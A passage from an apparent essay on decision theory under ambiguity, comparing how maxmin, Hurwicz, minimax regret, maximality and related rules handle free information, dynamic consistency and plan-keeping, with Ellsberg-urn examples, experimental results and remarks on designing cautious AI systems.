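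This argument doesn't rely on the maxmin rule or any method of updating, so a different method only changes which plan the agent breaks. For example, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the probabilities that made the evidence most likely. Once the agent learns "not yellow", only λ = 2/3 remains, so red has a chance of 2/3 and the agent picks it. It therefore carries out its plan to choose bet IV over bet III, but breaks its plan to choose bet I over bet II.

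The converse also holds, so Savage's sure-thing principle is equivalent to dynamic consistency and consequentialism together. Under Savage's definition, an agent prefers f to g given evidence E if, before learning E, it would prefer f to g after both were changed to give the same outcome in every case where E is false. This definition works only if it doesn't matter which common outcome is chosen, and the sure-thing principle guarantees that. Preferences defined this way are dynamically consistent and ignore whatever E has ruled out.

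Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, describes the conflict as a folk theorem. A theory can have any two of unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but not all three. One compromise is to require the set of probabilities to be rectangular, which preserves dynamic consistency by restricting attitudes to ambiguity.

The underlying ideas are older. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that violating the independence axiom of expected utility theory can make an agent averse to information. In 1989, Mark Machina described consequentialism as cutting the decision tree at the current choice and considering only the part still ahead. He was writing about people who know all the probabilities but depart from expected utility, and he argued that they should keep their plans and give up consequentialism.

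### The charge that ambiguity aversion is irrational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use this conflict to argue against ambiguity aversion. They borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler: a choice is rational for someone if they wouldn't regret it after seeing it analysed, without any new information. People who judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts fail this test, because they are embarrassed when they see the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices lead people to avoid information and be influenced by sunk costs, and that most economists would consider such behaviour absurd or irrational.

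They think a person who would pay not to see evidence should be as embarrassed as a statistician who chose not to look at all the data. They find it especially odd here because ambiguity is usually modelled to reflect people's lack of reliable information, which should make them want more of it.

The sunk-cost objection applies to agents that keep their plans. Suppose an agent can choose between bets I and II, and can pay S in advance to turn them into bets III and IV. It then hears whether the ball is yellow and, if not, picks black or red. Without paying, its best plan is black, which guarantees 10/3. If it pays, its best plan is red, which guarantees 20/3 − S. It therefore pays whenever S is below 10/3. At a price of 3 it pays and later picks red, and at a price of 4 it doesn't pay and later picks black. But when it picks a colour, it has the same information in both cases, and the payoffs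 of the two colours differ by the same amount. The cases differ only in the money it has already spent, which economics students are taught to ignore.

Siniscalchi replied in the same issue of the journal that the sunk cost S doesn't itself change whether the agent picks red or black. If S were zero, an agent on the "paid" branch would still pick red and one on the "unpaid" branch would still pick black, because it made a different plan for each. The price only determines which branch the agent takes. By definition, an agent that gives up consequentialism lets its past plans affect its present choice, so pointing this out isn't a separate objection.

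Siniscalchi nevertheless dislikes giving up consequentialism, and offers another example against doing so. An urn holds 30 black balls, at most 30 red ones, and the rest are yellow. A ball is drawn, and the agent learns that it is not yellow before betting on black or red. To carry out a plan that was optimal beforehand, the agent may have to discard some of its probability distributions, and how many depends on what yellow would have paid. If yellow would have paid as much as a winning bet, one updating rule designed to preserve plans discards every distribution except the one that makes all three colours equally likely. If yellow would have paid nothing, the rule keeps them all. The agent has learned the same thing in both cases, but it treats the urn as ambiguous only in the second. This is a serious drawback of preserving plans if ambiguity is supposed to reflect the quality of the agent's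 information, as Ellsberg thought.

Siniscalchi denies that the agent in the two-step tree is averse to information. An agent that chooses before the announcement has less information, but it also chooses with its present preferences, before they change. It may be paying to use those preferences, not to avoid the information. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 isn't necessarily fond of risk, since the gamble also pays more on average.

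Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment, the ability to fix now what will be done later. They accept that a player in a game may want to commit to influence an opponent, and that a smoker may throw away cigarettes because the craving won't yield to argument. But they argue that a person adopts a set of probabilities to help them think, and can change it if it leads to choices they will later want to escape. Siniscalchi answers that nobody is addicted to a decision rule, and that a person who disliked the choices it led to would already have dropped it. He thinks we should let people reconsider as long as they like, and then take the preferences that survive as given, even if they conflict over time. In his view, anyone who still objects is expressing a taste for consistency.

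In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein conceded that Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley, another pioneer of the field, had exposed important weaknesses in the foundations of economics, because the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. So an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms with a probability for red that it has no good reason to hold.

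Consistency isn't the only thing a designer has to care about. But Siniscalchi's defence is weaker for an AI than for a person. It relies on respect for preferences that someone has examined and kept, whereas an AI's designers have yet to choose its decision rule, and they can count a rule's conflicts over time as a reason against it. They may also be able to give the AI a way to commit to a plan, which a person lacks.

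### Separating information from commitment

Siniscalchi's reply suggests a way to measure the two effects. Let a policy be a complete instruction that names an option for each thing the agent might hear. Then compare three values, all of them calculated beforehand by the agent's own rule:

- V₀, the value of the best option if the agent hears nothing;
- V₁, the value of the best policy if the agent will hear the information and can commit to any policy;
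- V₂, the value of the policy that it will actually follow if it can't commit.

The total effect of the information, V₂ − V₀, is the sum of the value of the information itself, V₁ − V₀, and the harm from lost commitment, V₂ − V₁.

| Decision | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | Information | Commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's urn in two steps | 20/3 | 20/3 | 10/3 | 0 | −10/3 | −10/3 |
| Siniscalchi's variant | 10/3 | 20/3 | 10/3 | +10/3 | −10/3 | 0 |
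| Bradley and Steele's two urns | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the two-step tree, the announcement is useless even to an agent that can commit, because both bets pay the same on yellow. Siniscalchi changes the payoffs to make the announcement useful, so that the agent chooses between a bet on black or yellow and a bet on red. Without the announcement, the agent bets on black or yellow, which guarantees 10/3. With the announcement and the ability to commit, it could bet on red if the ball isn't yellow and on black or yellow if it is. It would then win on red or yellow, which is worth 20/3. If it can't commit, it will bet on black or yellow even after hearing "not yellow", so it still gets 10/3 and gains nothing from the announcement.

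For the two urns, the best policy is to bet no matter which urn is named, which is worth as much as betting without knowing. But the agent will decline to bet once it hears the name, so the whole loss of 1 comes from its inability to commit, not from the information.

The value of the information itself is never negative, and the proof takes only a few lines. Among the policies are the constant ones, which name the same option whatever the agent hears. Always choosing f pays the same in every case as choosing f with no information, so the two have the same value. The best policy is at least as good as the best constant policy, and therefore at least as good as the best option without information. For a maxmin agent this gives

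V₁ = max over policies d of ( min over p in C of Eₚ[u(d)] )  ≥  max over options f of ( min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)] ) = V₀.

The same reasoning holds for any complete and transitive ranking of policies, since it relies only on having more policies to choose from. Losing the ability to commit can never help the agent by that ranking, because the agent could have committed to whatever it will actually do.

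A standing order to give the drug whatever the genetic test shows would therefore remove the hospital system's reason to avoid the test, but only if the order is binding. If the system can revise the order after the result comes in, following its own rule will lead it to do so.

### Values that depend on the decision rule

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) uses the same idea of ranking whole policies in advance. It distinguishes the value of information to an agent that follows a given rule from the range of values obtained by taking each probability in the set separately. The agent's value can fall outside that range.

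Suppose there are two states and two options. One option gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. If the first state has a known probability x, learning the state is worth 1 − |2x − 1|, which is at most 1. For a maxmin agent that considers every x possible, either option guarantees only −1. Learning the state guarantees it 1, so the information is worth 2 to it. The information is worth this much only if the agent can't randomise. Tossing a coin between the options would guarantee it an expected payoff of 0, and the information would then be worth 1.

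Iskandar also applies the two measures to a published model of a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Under the reference probabilities, settling every uncertainty in the model is worth about £329 per patient. Across the set of probabilities, the value ranges from about £84 to £514, and under the maxmin rule it is about £189. A health service that followed the maxmin rule but used the reference figure to set its research budget would spend more than the rule justifies.

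Perfect information, which reveals the exact state, always has a value of at least zero under the maxmin rule. An agent that knows the state can choose the best option for it, so it does at least as well in every state as it would with any fixed option, and therefore at least as well under every probability, including the worst. It doesn't need to commit to a plan in advance, because once it knows the state, no ambiguity remains that could make it change its mind. In Ellsberg's urn, hearing the exact colour before choosing between bets III and IV guarantees a win of 10, so the information is worth 10/3. Hearing only whether the ball is yellow has a value of −10/3.

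Iskandar proves that the value of partial information is at least zero if the agent may use constant policies, and shows how it can be negative otherwise. In the example, an agent sees a signal that is either 0 or 1, and can act or do nothing. If it acts, it gains 1 when the signal matches a hidden factor and loses 1 when it doesn't. The agent doesn't know whether the two always match or never do. Doing nothing guarantees 0. But if the agent has to act after one signal and do nothing after the other, its worst expected result is −1/2.

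Iskandar describes this as a static counterpart of Bradley and Steele's problem, but the likeness is only partial. Bradley and Steele's agent is free to ignore the name of the urn, and it does follow a constant policy, since it declines either way, but that policy is the wrong one. Such an agent needs more than the option of ignoring the evidence for information to be safe. It must be able to choose, before the evidence arrives, what it will do regardless of what the evidence shows.

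### Disliking information without breaking a plan

The proof that information can't hurt assumes that an agent values a policy the same whether or not it will learn something along the way, as long as the final payoffs are the same. Economists call this assumption reduction. Li (2013) drops it in *Preferences for Information and Ambiguity*. The resulting agent is dynamically consistent and ambiguity-averse, but it can still prefer not to receive information.

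Li introduces the idea with two doctoral students waiting to hear about jobs. Websites post rumours about which universities are interviewing. The rumours can't change what either student should do, but one checks them constantly and the other avoids them. Under the standard theory, neither should care whether they see the rumours.

Li's agent evaluates a bet by working backwards. For each announcement it might hear, it finds the sure payment it would then consider as good as the bet. It then applies its rule to those payments. If it uses the maxmin rule, it considers a separate worst case at each stage, and the two may come from different probabilities in its set, as if an opponent could set the odds once before any information arrives and again after each announcement.

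In one of Li's examples, translated to Ellsberg's urn, the agent knows that there are between 15 and 45 yellow balls, and hence between 15 and 45 red ones. It can have a sure 0.49 or a bet that pays 1 on red or yellow. With no information, it takes the bet, worth 2/3. Suppose instead that it will hear whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. If the ball is yellow, the bet pays 1. If not, the chance of red could be as low as 1/3, so the agent takes the 0.49. Since the chance of yellow could be as low as 1/6, the decision is now worth

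1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.49 = 0.575.

The announcement has reduced the value of the decision by about 0.09. Li divides such a change into an instrumental part, which comes from being able to adapt one's choice and is never negative, and an intrinsic part, which comes from evaluating the same options with information on the way. After the announcement, an agent that couldn't adapt its choice would value the bet at only 0.444, so its best option would be the sure 0.49. That is 0.177 less than the 2/3 it had before, and this loss is the intrinsic part. Being able to adapt adds back 0.085, which is the instrumental part.

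A sophisticated agent of Siniscalchi's kind would also value hearing the announcement at 0.575 and refuse it, but it differs from Li's agent in its attitude to commitment. If someone removed the sure 0.49 before the announcement, Siniscalchi's agent would be pleased, because it would still value the remaining bet at 2/3. Li's agent would object, because its value would fall from 0.575 to 0.444. Li points out that this difference could serve as a test, since an agent of Li's kind never wants fewer options. Letting an AI fix its policy in advance would therefore solve the problem only for Siniscalchi's agent.

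Li proves that a maxmin agent of this kind never prefers to get partial information about a bet it can't change, and that it strictly dislikes the information for some bet exactly when its set of probabilities is not rectangular. The agent always likes perfect information, which tells it everything at once, at least as much as any partial information.

Information has a value of at least zero to an agent if it would fully reveal the payoff of the option the agent would have chosen without it. The simplest example is an option with a sure payoff. If an agent's best uninformed choice is to do nothing, for a known payoff, then after seeing the evidence it will switch only to something that guarantees more. So a cautious system that would otherwise do nothing has no reason of this kind to refuse free information. The agents that might refuse it are those that already hold a valuable bet.

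It is less clear whether anyone behaves like Li's agent. Li cites experiments in which people violated reduction when they knew the chances, including one in which more frequent feedback made people less willing to invest in risky assets they were committed to holding. Li knew of no direct evidence from situations where the chances are unknown.

### What people give up in experiments

*A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012) reports that more people act in line with consequentialism than with dynamic consistency, and that the difference is larger among ambiguity-averse people. The details are in the working paper (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009).

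Ninety people took part in Mannheim in December 2008. The urn held 30 balls, of which 10 were yellow and 20 were blue or green in unknown proportions. Participants made Ellsberg's two choices and then made both again on the understanding that the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4. Participants also rated how strongly they preferred each choice, and the researchers excluded six people as indifferent because they gave a rating of zero.

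Of the other 84, 46 were ambiguity-averse, 32 were neutral and 6 sought ambiguity. The table shows which principles their choices respected.

| Principles respected | Averse | Neutral | Seeking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | impossible | 21 | impossible | 21 |
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 3 | 6 | 44 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | impossible | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |

Overall, 77.4% of participants respected consequentialism and 32.1% respected dynamic consistency. People choosing at random would respect consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time, but that difference doesn't explain the result. Among participants who were not neutral toward ambiguity, 79% respected consequentialism, far more than expected by chance, and only 12% respected dynamic consistency, significantly fewer than expected by chance. Among the ambiguity-averse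 participants whose updating method Dominiak and colleagues could classify, prior-by-prior updating fitted the choices of 82.9%, and maximum likelihood updating fitted the rest.

Participants made all four choices on one sheet before any draw, and each choice had its own draw. This is a weakness of the design, because nobody made a plan, received evidence and then had a chance to abandon the plan. People who had just announced a plan might be more reluctant to drop it.

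In *Testing dynamic consistency and consequentialism under ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) used another variation of the three-colour urn and asked people to choose both before and after receiving a signal. About a third of the participants were ambiguity-averse, and most of these respected consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency. Violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism. In both studies, then, ambiguity-averse people tended to consider only what could still happen, as the maxmin agent in the two-step tree does.

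Neither study found that people without ambiguity aversion always keep their plans. In the Mannheim experiment, 11 of the 32 neutral participants violated at least one principle. In the later experiment, 42% of participants were neutral, and only around two thirds of those satisfied both principles. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, offers an explanation. Someone may start with a single best guess, that all three colours are equally likely, and be indifferent between betting on any of them. When they hear that the ball isn't green, they may infer that the urn holds few green balls and therefore many blue ones, and start to prefer blue. They abandon their earlier indifference because their guess about the urn has changed, without any dislike of unknown chances. An agent that changes its plan after new evidence is therefore not necessarily ambiguity-averse.

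## Which decision rules refuse information

Maxmin expected utility is one way to choose with a set of probabilities. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* surveys several others, and a designer who wants a cautious AI that is still willing to learn might look for a rule among them. The two urns are a convenient test. The bet on black is worth 1 beforehand. If q is the share of black marbles in urn X, the bet is worth 4q − 1 after "X" and 3 − 4q after "Y". Either value could be anywhere from −1 to 3.

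An agent has a reason to avoid the announcement if it foresees that it will decline the bet whichever urn is named, but not if it foresees that it will bet either way. So we only need to check whether an agent following each rule still bets once it knows the urn.

### Three alternatives to maxmin

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the worst case against the best. With a weight of α on the worst case, the value of an option f is

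α × ( min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)] ) + (1 − α) × ( max over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)] ).

This is the maxmin rule if α is 1. Once the agent knows the urn, the bet is worth α × (−1) + (1 − α) × 3 = 3 − 4α and declining is worth 0, so the agent refuses the information only if α is greater than 3/4.

Minimax regret compares options with each other. The regret of an option under a given probability is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best available, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

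min over f of ( max over p in C of ( max over g of Eₚ[u(g)] − Eₚ[u(f)] ) ).

When the agent hears "X", its largest regret is 1 if it bets, because X may hold no black marbles, and 3 if it declines, because X may hold only black marbles. It therefore bets, and by symmetry it also bets after "Y", so learning does it no harm.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives each probability p in the set a weight μ(p) and values an option at

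sum over p of μ(p) × φ( Eₚ[u(f)] ).

If φ is a straight line, the agent averages its probabilities into one and maximises expected utility. If φ curves downwards, the agent gives lower scores to options whose expected utility varies across the set. A common choice is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the agent puts half its weight on q = 0 and half on q = 1. Once it knows the urn, betting scores −½(eᵃ + e^(−3a)) and declining scores −1, so it declines if eᵃ + e^(−3a) > 2, which happens when a exceeds about 0.61. If the agent spreads its weight evenly over all values of q, the threshold rises to about 2.15.

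| Rule | Score for betting, urn known | Score for declining | Pays to avoid learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Hurwicz | 3 − 4α | 0 | If α is above 3/4 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 1 | 3 | No |
| Smooth, weight on the extremes | −½(eᵃ + e^(−3a)) | −1 | If a is above about 0.61 |

A rule that accepts information in one example may refuse it in another, because these thresholds depend on the stakes. If the bet gains 1.1 on black and loses 1 on white, it is worth 0.05 before the agent knows the urn. A Hurwicz agent then refuses the information if α is above 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. If we bring the gain close enough to the loss, any Hurwicz agent with α above one half will refuse, and so will any smooth agent with a above zero.

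Minimax regret passes every test in this family but fails on Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the agent knows that at least nine of the 90 balls are red. If it chooses between bet III (black or yellow) and bet IV (red or yellow) before any announcement, its largest regret is 3.33 for III and 2.33 for IV, so it takes IV. If it waits and hears that the ball isn't yellow, its largest regret is 3.33 for black and 5.38 for red, so it picks black. Because it foresees that waiting will leave it with bet III, it will pay any fee below 0.5 to choose before the announcement.

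### The cost of ranking every option

Bradley and Steele trace such refusals to a conflict between two axioms of expected utility theory. Ordering requires an agent to rank any two options, and to do so consistently. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a third option C. Maxmin, the Hurwicz rule and the smooth model all keep ordering and violate independence. (Minimax regret is a different case, because its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available.)

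The urn example shows how violating independence leads an agent to refuse information. Let A be no bet, B a bet on black from urn X, and C a bet on black from urn Y. A maxmin agent prefers A to B, because B could be worth −1. But if a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its choice or C, the agent prefers to choose B, because a coin flip between B and C is worth 1 under every probability, while a coin flip between A and C is worth ½ × (3 − 4q), which could be as low as −½.

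Now suppose the agent gets C if the coin picks Y, and may choose between A and B if the coin picks X. If it chooses before the toss, it takes B and has a prospect worth 1. If it waits to hear "X", it takes A, so waiting amounts to the mixture of A and C. It will pay up to 1.5 to choose without the information. The same construction works for any agent that prefers A to B but reverses its preference when both are mixed with C. Bradley and Steele read a 1993 theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton as ruling out any theory that uses sets of probabilities, keeps ordering and always avoids the problem. They therefore recommend giving up ordering, which lets some options go unranked.

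### Maximality and the divided committee

Maximality does this. It forbids an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set:

f is permitted if there is no g such that Eₚ[u(g)] > Eₚ[u(f)] for every p in C.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a numerical example to show how choices under maximality differ from those under maxmin and several other rules. In the two-urn case, maximality requires the agent to bet if it doesn't know the urn, since betting is worth 1 under every probability and declining is worth 0. Once it knows the urn, the bet could be worth more or less than 0, so the rule permits both betting and declining. The agent therefore can't predict how it will use the information, which makes the information hard to value beforehand.

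Bradley and Steele imagine the set of probabilities as a committee whose members share the same utilities but each have a single probability function. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. By Good's theorem, each member should want to hear the name of the urn. Mrs Black would bet if told it is X and decline if told it is Y, for an expected gain of 1.5. Mr White would do the reverse and expect the same gain. It seems, then, that the committee should vote unanimously to learn the name.

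Bradley and Steele reject this argument because each member assumes that he or she will control the later decision, which the whole committee will make. They compare the committee to Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board. He knows he will jump if he is untied, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Mrs Black must likewise base her vote on what she expects the committee to choose later. If she knew that the committee settled its disagreements by the maxmin rule, she would expect it to decline whichever urn was named, and she would vote against learning.

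Under maximality, the later choice is undetermined, so Bradley and Steele keep every possibility. Mrs Black considers four ways in which the committee might act after it learns the urn:

- bet only on X, worth 1.5 to her;
- bet on both urns, worth 1;
- decline both, worth 0;
- bet only on Y, worth −0.5.

For Mrs Black, paying a fee δ to avoid learning is worth 1 − δ, while learning might yield as little as −0.5 or as much as 1.5. Bradley and Steele's rule forbids an option only if, for every member, the best it might yield is below the worst that some alternative might yield. If the fee is small, 1 − δ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so Mrs Black's figures alone are enough for the rule to permit the agent either to learn or to pay not to.

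The rule permits payments larger than the bet is worth. With Mrs Black's figures, it rules out paying only when 1 − δ falls below −0.5, that is, when the fee δ exceeds 1.5. The agent may therefore pay 1.4 to keep a bet worth 1, whereas a maxmin agent would never pay more than 1. Such a payment makes sense only as protection against a later self that might bet on the wrong urn. Bradley and Steele chose the most permissive plausible way of comparing uncertain future choices because if even that had required agents to pay for ignorance, stricter ways would have too.

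### Why maximality never requires a refusal

Their theorem states that maximality always permits learning free evidence, even when it also permits paying to avoid it. The proof applies Good's theorem to one committee member at a time.

Take any member, with probability function p. For each possible result E of the observation, let f_E be the option that this member thinks best given E. Maximality permits f_E after E, because no option beats it under p, and so none beats it under every probability in the set. Choosing f_E after each result is therefore one of the ways in which the committee might act. By Good's theorem, this member values that course at

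sum over E of p(E) × Eₚ[u(f_E) given E]  ≥  max over f of Eₚ[u(f)].

The right-hand side is the highest expected value available without learning, under this member. So the best that learning might yield is at least as good, under the same member, as any option without it. Refusing to learn therefore can't be better than learning under every member, so maximality can't forbid learning.

The result also holds for E-admissibility, a stricter rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi. It permits an option only if the option has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set:

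f is permitted if there is some p in C such that Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every g.

Maximality permits an option if, for each rival, some probability makes the option at least as good as that rival, even if the probability differs from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires the same probability for all rivals. Suppose an event could have any probability from 0 to 1. One ticket pays 1 if it happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third pays 0.45 for certain. Maximality permits the third ticket, because it beats the first if the event is impossible and the second if the event is certain. E-admissibility rules it out, because under any probability one of the other tickets has an expected value of at least 0.5.

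If the agent could also toss a coin to choose between the first two tickets, maximality would forbid the third as well, since the coin toss is worth 0.5 under every probability. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that allowing such mixtures doesn't always make the rules agree. If the set of probabilities leaves out part of its boundary, comparing options in pairs can still fail to pick out exactly the options that are best under some probability in the set.

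With only two options, the two rules agree. An E-admissible agent may choose to learn the name of the urn or pay not to, and once it hears the name, it may bet or decline. Teddy Seidenfeld examined free evidence under both maxmin and E-admissibility in 2004, and in 2008 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld analysed a decision much like the two-urn decision. Bradley and Steele differ from Seidenfeld in insisting that no single member controls the later choice.

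They conclude that we should weaken the demand that a rational agent never pay to avoid free evidence, and require only that avoiding it is never the sole permitted choice. They also reject the reply that evidence isn't really "free" if an agent would pay to avoid it, because that would make the original demand true by definition and useless as a test. Maximality and E-admissibility meet the weaker demand, but maxmin doesn't.

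### What breaks the tie?

A theory of rationality can permit either choice, but a machine has to make one. The theorem depends on the later choice being open, so that the committee might do whatever any one of its members would do. This condition may fail if a designer adds a tie-breaking method that the AI can predict. The table shows what happens in the two-urn case.

| How the AI breaks ties | What it does once it knows the urn | Value of learning | Does maximality now require it to pay a small fee not to learn? |
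|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Declines | 0 | Yes, if the fee is below 1 |
| Fair coin | Bets half the time | 1/2 | Yes, if the fee is below 1/2 |
| One chosen member, such as Mrs Black | Bets on X only | −1/2 to 3/2, depending on q | No |
| Its earlier plan | Bets | 1 | No |

The first two methods make the AI refuse information again. If the AI knows that it will break ties by the worst case, then under every probability learning is worth 0 and paying the fee is worth 1 − δ, so maximality forbids learning. Breaking ties at random also leads to refusal, for smaller fees. Designers of cautious systems should be wary of this, since comparing worst cases is an obvious way to choose between options that the evidence leaves open.

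Requiring the AI to learn whenever it is allowed to doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that hears the name of the urn and then declines still gives up a bet worth 1, so hearing the name leaves it worse off.

If one member breaks all ties, the AI has no reason to refuse free information, because it acts like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with that member's probabilities and Good's theorem applies. But it gives up the caution that was the reason for using a set. If Mrs Black decides, the AI will bet on X every time, as if it knew that every marble in X was black.

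### Keeping the plan unless something is clearly better

The remaining method has a longer history in economics. In 1986, Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with a set of probabilities prefers one option to another only if the first is better under every probability in the set. He also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent leaves its current plan only for something it prefers. He added this assumption to stop the agent from switching between options it can't rank.

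Beissner and Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study agents of this kind trading in a financial market over several dates. They prove that nobody changes plans when news arrives if every agent updates prior by prior and consumes a positive amount in every situation. For a single agent, this follows because any plan it has good reason to adopt is best under some probability p in its set. When news arrives, the updated set contains p conditioned on the news, and the rest of the plan is still best under that probability. No alternative can then be better under every probability in the set, so inertia keeps the agent on its plan.

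This argument fails for an updating rule that discards p. In one of their examples there are four states. States 2 and 3 each have a known probability of 1/4, while states 1 and 4 share the other half in unknown proportions. Two traders plan to split the final goods equally in every state, which they can justify by treating all four states as equally likely. They then hear that the state is 1 or 2. Prior-by-prior updating gives state 1 a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. This range includes 1/2, so the traders keep their plan. Maximum likelihood updating gives state 1 a probability of exactly 2/3, so the traders want different portfolios and trade again. Each ends up with a quarter of the final goods after one piece of news and three quarters after the other. By their initial preferences, both would have done better to keep the equal split.

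A drawback of prior-by-prior updating is that it can make known probabilities unknown, an effect called dilation. State 2 had a probability of exactly 1/4 before the news, and afterwards its probability could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Beissner and Zierhut prove that no updating rule that obeys Bayes' law can both guarantee consistent plans and prevent dilation. Among the rules that obey Bayes' law, only maximum likelihood updating always prevents it. In the urn example, inertia doesn't prevent dilation, but it stops dilation from changing what the agent does.

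The market result doesn't guarantee that an individual agent will always keep its plan. If other traders use a different updating rule, their trades can move prices and give even a prior-by-prior updater a reason to change its plan. Inertia also makes an agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that planned to bet before learning which urn it faced will still bet, while one that learned this first and started with no bet will stay out, although both have the same information and options. This agent therefore also gives up consequentialism, but only when its probabilities don't determine the choice.

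With inertia, the hospital system would order the drug for every patient as planned, and would stop after a genetic test only if stopping was better under every plausible probability. The system would no longer have a reason to avoid the test, but its designers would have to be confident that the original plan was a sensible default. Designers have also proposed leaving options unranked to make an AI willing to be shut down.

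### Trusting a better-informed self

An agent that may pay to avoid evidence can still respect the opinions it would form after seeing that evidence. Molinari (2023) makes this precise in *Trust the Evidence* by asking whether an agent treats its future, better-informed self as an expert.

For an agent with a single probability function, treating someone as an expert usually means matching their probabilities. If you learn that the expert thinks rain is 70% likely, you should think so too. For an agent with a set of probability functions, this principle conflicts with dilation. The agent at the urns knows that its future self will give black a range of 0 to 1 whichever urn it hears. If it had to match its future self, it should already have that range, even though it knows that the chance of black is one half. Some philosophers conclude from such conflicts that imprecise probabilities are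 irrational. Another view is that agents have reason to avoid free evidence only in "unreflective" inquiries, where their way of revising beliefs violates even a weak principle of this kind. On that view, the remedy is a norm of rational choice that applies across time instead of separately at each moment.

Molinari keeps the imprecise probabilities and changes the principle. In Molinari's version, an agent accepts a gamble if the gamble has positive expected value under every probability in the agent's set. The agent trusts an expert if, on learning only that the expert would accept a gamble, it would accept the gamble too. Molinari proves that an agent that updates prior by prior always trusts its informed self, provided that every probability in its set gives every possibility some chance.

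Suppose an observation has three possible results, and the informed agent would accept a gamble after either the first or the third. The gamble then has a positive expected value under every probability given either of those results. Under each probability, its expected value given "the first or the third" is a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is also positive. The agent can therefore accept the gamble knowing only that its informed self would.

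Molinari also states the result in terms of a black box. Suppose there are two options and one is the default. The box contains the other option if the informed self strictly prefers it, meaning that it is better under every probability in the updated set. Otherwise, the box contains the default. The agent never strictly prefers the default to the box, and it strictly prefers the box if there is any chance that the box contains the other option. At the urns, the informed self has no strict preference, so if betting is the default, the box contains the bet, which is what an agent with inertia would choose. The agent that pays to avoid learning is instead worried about what its informed self will do when it has no strict preference.

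The result covers choices between two options, and Molinari leaves open how to extend it to choices among more than two. Molinari also acknowledges that defenders of maxmin may reject the notion of preference the result relies on. A maxmin agent at the urns declines after the announcement even though declining isn't better under every probability.

The same definition of trust can apply to other people, but the proof doesn't show that an agent must trust them. Molinari gives the example of three scientists considering three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each scientist gives a different hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. You want to defer to whichever scientist is most accurate, but none of them is sure who that is. A stricter principle, which requires you to adopt an expert's exact probabilities, makes this impossible. If you learned that the most accurate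 scientist was the one who favoured the first hypothesis, you could infer that it was true, yet you would have to give it a probability of only 0.8. Under Molinari's principle you can defer to the most accurate scientist, but if you have a single probability function, you can do so only if it is a weighted average of the scientists' probability functions.

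## Choosing beliefs that keep plans consistent

An agent with inertia keeps its plan by basing some of its choices on its history. If a designer wants a maxmin agent to consider only what can still happen, they can change its set of probabilities instead. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, worked out which sets keep such an agent's plans consistent.

### Rectangular sets

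Any probability over events that unfold in steps combines the chances of the next piece of news with the chances of everything later given that news. For the two urns, the one-step chances are ½ for "X" and ½ for "Y", and the later chances are the chances of black given each name.

A set of probabilities is rectangular if combining one-step chances from any member with later conditional chances from any others always gives a member of the set. The name comes from geometry, since a rectangle contains every pairing of its horizontal and vertical positions. The two-urn set isn't rectangular. It has one member in which urn X holds no black marbles and another in which urn Y holds none. A rectangular set with both of these members would also need one in which *neither* urn holds any, but the agent knows that at least one does.

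With a rectangular set, a maxmin agent can value a plan by working backwards. Let h be the plan, u(hₜ) the utility it gives at time t, β a discount factor, and m any of the one-step chances the agent considers plausible at that point. Then

Vₜ(h) = min over m of ( u(hₜ) + β × Eₘ[Vₜ₊₁(h)] ).

The agent works backwards, first finding the plan's worst-case value after each possible piece of news, and then the worst one-step chances of arriving at those values. For a rectangular set, this gives the same answer as searching the whole set for the single worst probability. The set contains every combination of one-step and later chances, so some member combines the worst of both. The two methods give different answers for the original two-urn set, where working backwards values the bet at −1 and searching the whole set values it at 1.

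Dynamic consistency follows from the recursion. Suppose plans g and h have the same payoff today, and tomorrow the agent will like h at least as much as g whatever it learns. Then Vₜ₊₁ is at least as high for h as for g in every case. Its average is therefore at least as high for h under any one-step probabilities, and so is the lowest of those averages. The agent therefore likes h at least as much as g today.

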